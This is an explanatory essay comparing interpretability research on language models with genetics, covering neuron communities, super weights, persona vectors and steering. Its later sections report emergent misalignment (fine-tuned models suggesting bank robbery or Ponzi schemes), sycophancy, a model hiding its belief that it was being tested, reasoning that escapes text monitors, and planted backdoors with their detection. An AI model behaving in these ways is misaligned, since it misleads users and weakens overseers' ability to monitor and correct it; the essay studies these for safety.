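Researchers usually pick a behaviour first and then look for the parts responsible. Shilov and colleagues instead looked first for neurons that repeatedly matter together, then asked what those neurons do. Geneticists made a similar change when they replaced candidate-gene studies with genome-wide association studies (GWAS).

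They began with ten million prompts, taken mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt they estimated how much each neuron influenced the token that the model considered most likely to come next:

influence = | h × (slope of ln p with respect to h) |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. The product approximates how much ln p would change if the activation went to zero. They checked the score on arithmetic problems, for which other researchers had already used a slower method to identify the important neurons in one layer. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of the known ones, depending on the type of problem.

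For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then built a graph, linking two neurons if both were kept for the same prompts much more often than expected by chance. For example, if two neurons are each kept for 1% of ten million prompts, both would be kept for about 1,000 of the same prompts by chance. To be linked, they would need to share roughly 1,250.

A standard algorithm then divided the graph into communities, groups of neurons with many strong links to each other and few to neurons outside the group. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six levels of fineness, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were on the list for more than a fifth of all prompts, and left them running in every test.

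Neurons that matter together need not cause anything together, so the last step was to intervene. On a further ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured how far the model's prediction moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the probability of token w before the intervention and q(w) is its probability afterwards, then

KL = the sum, over all tokens w, of p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

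The divergence is 0 when the prediction stays the same. Suppose the model was certain of its next token beforehand. A divergence of 0.2 then means that the token's probability has fallen to 82%, 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50%, and 5 means that it has fallen below 1%. A community had to pass three tests on a prompt:

- **Necessity:** switching off the community gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
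- **Sufficiency:** switching off all the other neurons in the same layers gives at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** switching off all the neurons in those layers, including the community, gives at least 0.7.

Without the third test, any group would look sufficient in a layer that had no bearing on the prediction.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound. One community of six neurons makes Llama follow this rule, with one neuron in each of six layers between the model's second and fourteenth. After "Diagnostic services play an", the most likely next word is normally "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the most likely word is "crucial".

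Shilov and colleagues tested the community of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers then switched off all 86,016 neurons in the six layers except the community and four neurons that are always on, and the median divergence was only 0.053. Switching off the six as well raised it to 3.15, which is less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. This may be because the other neurons in these layers push the model towards the wrong words when the six are missing.

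This is very different from the toxicity experiments, where the 256 most toxic neurons accounted for about 3% of the effect of training in Llama. But the six neurons are sufficient only within their own layers, since the attention heads and every neuron in the other layers stayed in place.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran a stricter test by also switching off neurons in the rest of the model. They studied subject–verb agreement in the same Llama model, measuring the margin between the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. With around 200 neurons left, the margin on new sentences was close to the intact model's. Removing those neurons and keeping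 the rest eliminated nearly all of the margin that the model's neurons provide.

### Spares inside a small group

A behaviour that depends on six neurons may still survive the loss of any one of them. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the "an" community had passed its tests. They switched off all the other neurons in the six layers, except those that are always on, and tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons. The table shows some of the results.

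| Members of the community left running | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest. On its own it reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the reduction with all six. Yet removing it while the other five are running changes almost nothing. An engineer who measured its effect size by deleting it would get a figure near zero and might conclude that it was one of a thousand tiny causes. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

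Other communities have no such spares. One group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the intact model repeats "Delta" with near certainty, but without the seven neurons it produces the generic word "location". Removing just one neuron from this group raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The other neurons in the same layers were already off in that test, so removing it might do less harm in an intact model, where others could compensate. The result still shows that redundancy varies a great deal, even between small groups in one model.

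### Neurons that serve one kind of task

The communities mostly handle small jobs. Han, Andreas and colleagues studied larger ones in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer.

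They then gave the model a different task and replaced the selected neurons' activations with the values those neurons have when the model is given the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Neurons selected on language tasks were the most specific. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains.

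However, the top 0.1% still amounts to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. The intervention also feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer, as well as removing information. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within a domain was only 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Social reasoning is the domain closest to how a chatbot treats its user.

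Han and colleagues also varied the number of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, again using the misleading activations. Within a domain, scores fell by 15.0 points with the top 0.05% of neurons, 18.3 with the top 0.1%, 29.0 with the top 1% and 43.0 with the top 5%. Going from the top 0.1% to the top 5% multiplied the number of neurons by fifty but only slightly more than doubled the drop. The strongest neurons matter far more than the average one, but the thousands ranked below them still add a good deal. By this measure, the tasks resemble a disease with a few strong genetic causes and many weak ones.

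### Single weights that wreck a model

The largest known effect of a single part comes from a "super weight", described in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Setting one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, an earlier model with about seven billion weights, made the model produce gibberish. Its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would give. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.1 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

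Yu and colleagues found that the super weight sits in an early layer, where it produces one enormous activation. That activation persists in the residual stream through all the later layers and ultimately lowers the scores of very common tokens such as "the" and the comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation but not the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. The researchers found between one and six such weights in every model they listed.

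In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag confirmed the effect in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They removed the weights that the earlier team had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised it from 13 to 47,951. They also removed the largest weights in five models that were not on the list, but this had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the earlier team had found theirs by looking for extreme activations and had pointed out that a super weight need not be the largest.

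Something similar may be true of larger parts. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal to such models.

Super weights show that a network can depend heavily on one number out of billions, but they are weak evidence about what causes dispositions. An embryo can't survive without many of its genes, yet nobody would call such a gene a cause of depression. Likewise, a chatbot without its super weight stops agreeing with mistaken users because it can no longer produce sentences. To show that a part causes one disposition, the engineer also has to show that the model's other abilities survive its removal. The evidence that the "an" community has a specific effect is much stronger. Of the 20,339 prompts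 on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

An important weight may also be a poor one to change. Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve two models at answering science questions by training only the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest as super weights. Accuracy fell to about 25%, the same as guessing. In OLMo-1B, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same parts of the network raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran that comparison only once.

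### How much of the model the communities cover

For 10.3% of held-out prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community that passed all three tests in at least one layer. For 8.7% of prompts, a single community passed in at least four layers, and for 3.3%, in at least twelve. Even these figures slightly overstate the method's success, because each community could pass on any subset of its layers and so had many chances. In a smaller run, communities with shuffled members covered about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones.

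The language model GPT-5.6 Terra sorted 5,281 of the communities by what they do. The overall pattern is clear, though some of the model's labels may be wrong.

| Type of behaviour | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases ("each other") | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding down or promoting one token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
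| Completing a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

None of these types is a disposition like sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user at the expense of the truth. Shilov and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Reserving neurons for one job uses up capacity, so it may be worthwhile only when the job is frequent and demands an exact answer, such as closing a parenthesis. Llama, unlike some experimental networks, was not trained to be sparse, so any such groups had to be useful enough to justify the capacity they use. This explanation is speculative, and frequent behaviours are also the easiest for the method to find.

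Shilov and colleagues reply that 10.3% is not an upper limit. Their method can miss a community if the prompts contain too few relevant examples, if the influence score fails to detect its neurons, or if the algorithm splits them up. At each setting, the algorithm also assigns each neuron to only one community, although a neuron may contribute to several. And they studied only the last token of each prompt, so they would miss neurons that act earlier in the text.

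Their own comparisons partly support this reply. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, coverage was below 3%, and a better score that included the slope more than tripled it. Other improvements seem to be exhausted, since going from six settings of the algorithm to fourteen raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%. For dispositions, the choice of prompts may matter most. Encyclopedia articles and mathematics pages rarely contain a user who wants a chatbot to confirm a false belief, so a search of such text is unlikely to find the neurons responsible, if they exist.

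### Searching for a disposition directly

Other researchers have looked for such neurons on purpose and found some signs of concentration, such as one or two neurons that account for about half of a true-or-false judgement. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) selected the neurons that best predicted sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models and retrained only those. These were about 3% of the neurons, more than the title suggests. In the smaller model, sycophantic answers fell from about 90% to 50%, the level expected by chance, on questions about philosophy and about language research, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions.

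In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. They recorded how much each neuron contributed while six language models answered trivia questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible. The statistical model used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons and identified false trivia answers with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

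Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow harmful instructions and abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Abandoning a correct answer in this way is a form of sycophancy, the disposition the engineer cares about, so this result is the most direct evidence that a tiny share of neurons can influence it.

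Later tests differ on how strong the influence is. In April, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reported that setting such neurons to zero in three models changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 of a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Because it measured hallucination rather than deference to the user, this result and the earlier one can both be right. In September, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that the neurons predict false answers and that suppressing them shifts accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does.

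The September study also explains why so few neurons were selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a statistical model built to use as few as possible keeps one and drops the rest. The selected neurons therefore stand in for a larger set whose activity rises and falls together, and no neuron was selected on all three sets of questions. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they try to identify the causal variant at a locus.

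## The view that many weights act through a few shared directions

Neurons whose activity rises and falls together may all write to the same direction in the residual stream. If so, a disposition could depend on millions of weights and still be easy to control. The engineer would achieve little by deleting one weight, or even a hundred, but she could suppress her chatbot's agreement with mistaken users by removing that direction. Geneticists have debated a similar idea since 2017.

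### Core genes and peripheral genes

That year Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard of Stanford University proposed the omnigenic model. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* describes the findings that led them to it. The signal for height came from almost the whole genome, although geneticists had expected the variants that affect a trait to cluster around its most important genes. For schizophrenia and two immune diseases, many of the variants lay in genes that nearly every cell uses for basic maintenance. Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, cite an estimate that between 71% and 100% of the genome's million-letter stretches contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia.

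Boyle, Li and Pritchard's explanation is that genes regulate one another. A core gene affects the trait directly. A peripheral gene affects it only by changing the activity of core genes, and almost any gene that is active in the relevant cells can do that. We can write this with the symbols of the liability model. If βᵢ is the effect of variant i on liability, and there are k core genes, then

βᵢ = aᵢ₁b₁ + aᵢ₂b₂ + … + aᵢₖbₖ

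Here aᵢ₁ is how much variant i changes the activity of the first core gene, and b₁ is how much that activity affects liability. The thousands of variants each have their own a's but share the same few b's.

The model also implies that peripheral genes account for most of the heritability because there are so many of them. According to *Chargaff’s second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, active genes outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. A gene's share of the variation in a trait grows with the square of its effect. If a typical peripheral gene had 30% of the effect of a core gene, it would account for 9% as much variation, and a hundred of them would account for nine times as much as one core gene. The core genes would then explain a tenth of the total.

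Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi, Pritchard and colleagues (2021) found roughly that proportion in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*. Nobody knows the core genes of most diseases in advance, so they studied three substances in the blood whose biology is well understood: urate, testosterone and the growth factor IGF-1. For urate, they had data on 318,526 people and found 222 separate signals. Eight of the ten genes already known to help move urate through the kidneys were close to a signal. Yet for all three traits, the leading pathways explained only about 10% of the heritability due to common variants, excluding one variant with a large effect on urate. The rest came from a background of around 10,000 variants per trait.

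These results support the claim that core genes exist, at least for simple traits, and that they explain little of the variation. They do not show that the 10,000 background variants act *through* the core genes. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues lacked the gene regulation data needed to test that part of the model, which matters most for the comparison with networks.

Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that core genes are an unwarranted assumption. Wray told Quanta Magazine that for most common diseases the search for a small group of core genes is a red herring, because the disease may come from disturbances at innumerable places in the genome, together with the environment. Boyle, Li and Pritchard had themselves allowed that some diseases might have no core genes. For those diseases, k in the formula might be nearly as large as the number of genes. The formula would still hold,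 but it would no longer identify a few genes worth acting on.

The evidence from schizophrenia is ambiguous. Subirana-Granés and colleagues report that a set of genes connected with TCF4, a gene that regulates others, remained associated with the disorder after researchers left out the variants in TCF4 itself. The omnigenic model predicts this result, but we would also expect it if the genes in the set matter for separate reasons.

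In 2024 Natália Ružičková, Michal Hledík and Gašper Tkačik of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) put the model into a testable mathematical form. Their version starts from a known map of which genes regulate which and calculates how a mutation's effect spreads through it, according to ISTA's *Understanding How Mutations Affect Diseases* (2024). They tried it on baker's yeast, whose map biologists know fairly well. The model predicted how active various genes would be and identified the mutation most likely to be responsible for a given change. They did not set out to predict traits better than a standard GWAS does, and applying the method to human disease would require a much better map of human gene regulation. For a neural network, engineers already have the complete map because they can read every weight.

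### Small variants and strong drugs

A genetic variant may have a small effect only because it changes a gene's activity slightly, and a drug can change that activity much more. Statins, the usual drugs for high cholesterol, block the enzyme that the gene HMGCR encodes. Variants in the region of HMGCR explain 0.4% of the variation in LDL ("bad") cholesterol, according to *Predicting the effect of statins on cancer risk using genetic variants*. But *Genome-Wide Study of Gene Variants Associated with Differential Cardiovascular Event Reduction* reports that statins generally lower LDL cholesterol by 22–34%.

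A person whose HMGCR variants put them one standard deviation above average will have LDL cholesterol √0.004 = 0.063 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation of LDL cholesterol is about a quarter of the average level, so the variants raise it by around 1.6%. A statin changes it by roughly 14 to 21 times as much.

Price, Spencer and Donnelly (2015), in *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases*, use statins to argue that small variant effects do not rule out a strong drug target. Antipsychotic drugs are a psychiatric example. They reduce hallucinations and delusions largely by blocking the dopamine D2 receptor, but common variants near the receptor's gene have only small effects on the risk of schizophrenia.

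Price and colleagues also describe how researchers corrected sickle cell disease in mice by acting on a gene that does not cause it. The disease comes from a mutation in a haemoglobin gene, but genome-wide studies of healthy variation led researchers to another gene, BCL11A, which reduces production of the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth. Switching off BCL11A in mice with the disease corrected their defects. Likewise, suppressing a behaviour by steering along a direction does not show that the behaviour comes from that direction.

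Suppose that when a user is wrong, the engineer's chatbot would normally have a margin of −2 for "Yes", and so would agree 12% of the time. A thousand weights each add 0.004, which raises the margin to 2 and the rate of agreement to 88%. Deleting one of these weights lowers the rate by about 0.04 of a percentage point. If 90% of what the weights add passes through one direction, removing that direction lowers the margin to −1.6 and the rate to 17%. If only half passes through it, removing it lowers the margin to 0, and the chatbot still agrees half the time. As long as other components do not compensate, the amount of the behaviour that remains measures how much of the weights' contribution bypasses the direction.

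### Directions for character traits

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the procedure. An automated process takes a plain-language description of the trait and generates two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Researchers can use the vector to steer a model, or to monitor it by measuring how much of the direction is present in its activations.

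*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested the method on several models. The original models expressed the unwanted traits at rates of 4% to 34%. Subtracting the persona vectors lowered these rates to below 6% in every model, and coherence stayed above 89% with one exception. These models had little of each trait to begin with, so the experiment does not show whether subtraction would control a strong disposition.

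Persona vectors also appear to persist through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in copies of models saved at different points of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. It found that the vectors were informative across these copies and after later stages of training. But it describes them as a summary of what the model represents, not a full account of the mechanism.

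### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. This result is puzzling if each behaviour has its own collection of small causes, but less so if the changed weights act through a quantity that many behaviours share.

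In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One GPT-4o model was fine-tuned only on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o along each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it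 made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Adding a large amount of a direction shows what the direction can do. Subtracting it gives better evidence about the fine-tuned models because it reduces something already there, though subtracting enough of it can also push a model past neutral towards the opposite behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment that came from insecure code. So few examples would hardly be enough to correct many unrelated causes one by one.

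Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate of ordinary models to as much as 62% and lowered that of misaligned models nearly to its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model acquires the features during pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthens them. If so, fine-tuning may need to change each weight only slightly to have a broad effect.

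### The same direction in separately trained models

If misalignment passes through one quantity, models that learn it from different examples should end up with the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do, a result summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Soligo and colleagues found each model's direction by averaging activations, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most of the similarities were above 0.8. Two random directions, each a list of 5,000 numbers, would nearly always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. They also showed that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

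In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the models also use the same components to produce the direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they measured how far each of 368 attention heads moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. Three random sets of five would have even one head in common only about once in a thousand times. However, the copies started from the same weights, which makes some overlap more likely.

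Haseeb and Tahir then had each misaligned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five selected heads | After replacing random heads (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
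| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads evidently matter a great deal, but this does not establish that only a few parts carry the behaviour, because a head's output also depends on everything the earlier layers have done. Replacing that output undoes the fine-tuning of the head itself and every earlier change that affects the answer through that head. Many small changes may therefore act through these five heads. They are not the only route, since well over half of the misalignment remained in the medical model. The test used just nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each.

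Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. On average, the transplanted outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models, whichever kind of bad advice each model learned from.

### One direction or several

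Most of these models had learned from bad advice. Li and colleagues used a wider range of training data and found that the directions often differ. They used insecure code, bad advice, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these tastes also causes some misalignment. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as computer code without changing the content. The table shows how similar the directions are between models with different training data, averaged over layers.

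| Model family | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

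Li and colleagues then removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Before any removal, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removing a direction taken from another model can therefore make misalignment worse. In this case, the direction may have held something that limited the medical model's misalignment.

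They also found that misalignment varied across prompts. Answers were most harmful when a prompt's activations resembled those of the training prompts, and became less harmful as the distance between them grew. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and training data. Fine-tuning that only increased a single quantity for all prompts would not produce this pattern.

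"Misalignment" may also be too broad a label. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using 8 models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates often differed widely in which behaviours they showed. "Sycophancy" may also cover several distinct behaviours, since retraining a few per cent of a model's neurons made it less sycophantic about philosophy but more so about politics.

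In another experiment, reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. They then steered it towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model. Two versions of the method raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. Yet the steered model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time, respectively. The honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning, but at least half of the misalignment did not depend on it.

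These results fit several shared directions better than a single one. In the formula, k would be larger than 1 but far smaller than the number of weights. Nobody has measured k for a disposition such as sycophancy, and the experiments with bad advice give little idea of how large it would be.

### Suppressing a trait or removing it

Steering and projection ablation work only while the researcher applies them. Similarly, a patient's cholesterol will rise again if they stop taking statins, because their genes and habits have not changed.

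Researchers use preventative steering to try to get a lasting result. They add the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ordinary fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its expression to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. The remaining expression may have come through other directions, or the researchers may have steered too weakly or in the wrong layer. They ran each setting only once, and for one model they estimated the layer from the best layer in a smaller model.

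Suppressing a direction can also affect other behaviour. Suppose d is the direction that the engineer removes and e is the direction for some other trait, both of length one. Removing d changes the reading of e as follows:

fall in the reading of e = (x·d)(d·e)

If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the activations contain 5 units of d, removing d lowers the reading of e by 3. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness. Steering only towards nervousness also made the model more careless, though by a smaller amount. Removing a direction for agreeing with mistaken users might likewise make a chatbot less polite.

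In the audit of preventative steering, subtracting a hallucination vector from a Llama model reduced its coherence to 40%. Persona vectors may also overlap with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Steering usually made the models in the audit safer, but the sycophancy vector in Llama was an exception. These side effects resemble pleiotropy. Unlike when deleting a thousand neurons, an engineer can measure the overlap between a few directions before she intervenes.

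### Reading activations as text

If the many weights behind a behaviour act through shared activations, researchers may be able to monitor it without tracing every weight. On 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey described a change of priorities along these lines at the AI company Anthropic. According to Lindsey (2026), the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is one of the more promising methods.

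The team also has a practical reason to look inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn away from complete explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions are only weak evidence about how networks are organised. A complete explanation may be difficult because the causes are so numerous, or because the tools for finding them are still poor.

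*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into text. One copy of the language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation. Researchers do not have to decide in advance which trait to look for, as they do with a persona vector. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

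The training does not check whether a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings by other methods. Even a correct description does not identify the weights that produce an activation, and detecting a disposition does not remove it. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence.

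## The view that the comparison with genetics misleads

A sceptic could accept every experiment described so far and still doubt that genetics helps to explain them. Geneticists compare many people whose workings they can't freely inspect or alter, while an engineer can do both with a single chatbot. Few people have made this case about networks, but researchers have long argued over what genetic associations explain, and several of their arguments also apply to networks.

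### Differences between people and the workings of one network

Researchers use a GWAS to study why some people develop schizophrenia and others do not, and an ablation to study what one network needs in order to behave as it does. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974 why such questions can have different answers, in an essay reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks to find how much each man contributed, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the wall between them. Geneticists avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in height within a population goes with genetic differences, rather than how much of one man's height comes from his genes. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with a different one.

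The difference is clearest for a part that everyone shares. In the liability model, a variant with effect β per copy, whose risk allele makes up a fraction p of all copies in the population, contributes this much variation:

variance = 2p(1 − p)β²

With p = 0.5 and β = 0.022, the variant accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in liability. If everyone has two copies of the allele, p = 1 and the variant accounts for none of it, however large β is. In *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later* (2016), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer gives the example of having two arms, which has a heritability of 0% although genes are plainly involved in growing them.

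Suppose that a company's chatbots all use an identical attention head to work out what the user believes, and that none could agree with a mistaken user without it. Comparing the more agreeable chatbots with the less agreeable ones would miss this head because it does not differ between them. Ablating it in any one of them would reveal its importance.

Lewontin also warned against using heritability to predict how well a treatment will work. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, as treatments for inherited metabolic disorders show. The philosopher Northcott later extended the critique, arguing that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure causal strength. Likewise, an engineer who learned that a disposition depends on a million weights would still not know whether a one-line instruction could suppress it.

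One reply is that engineers often want to explain differences too. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, and researchers studying emergent misalignment compare fine-tuned models with the originals. In these cases, the weights that changed are the natural candidates for causes, much as variants are in a GWAS.

Ablation also has a version of the problem Lewontin described. He called the analysis of variance "local" because its results hold only for a particular mix of genes and environments, unless the effects add up, with each cause making the same difference in every setting. The measured effect of a neuron, like that of a genetic variant, can depend on its surroundings. In Llama, the strongest of the six neurons that handle the word after "an" matters a great deal when the other five are off and hardly at all when they are on.

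### What a GWAS of networks would look like

A true equivalent of a GWAS would need a population of models. Researchers would collect many models with the same design, measure how strongly each one shows the disposition, and test every weight for an association with it. They would then combine the weights with the strongest associations into a score and check it on new models.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, did something close to this, though they did not describe it in genetic terms. They tried to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They used sets of clean and poisoned models from competitions on this problem. Each set contained between 120 and 288 models, sometimes divided among several designs.

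For each weight, Huster and colleagues measured how well its value alone separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They kept the 1,000 weights that separated the models best and combined them into a weighted sum, like a polygenic score. For models fine-tuned from a common original, they first subtracted the original's weights, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. They report that the detector works remarkably well on many sets of image and language models.

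A weighted sum of 1,000 weights can therefore reveal a planted behaviour, but many of those weights may have nothing to do with it. Suppose there are 250 models, half of them poisoned, with ten million weights each. Even if no weight were related to the backdoor, the best 1,000 would each reach about 0.64 or more by chance. Testing the weighted sum on held-out models, as Huster and colleagues did, shows that it contains real information, but not which weights provide it. A backdoor is also a poor stand-in for a disposition such as sycophancy, which needs no trigger.

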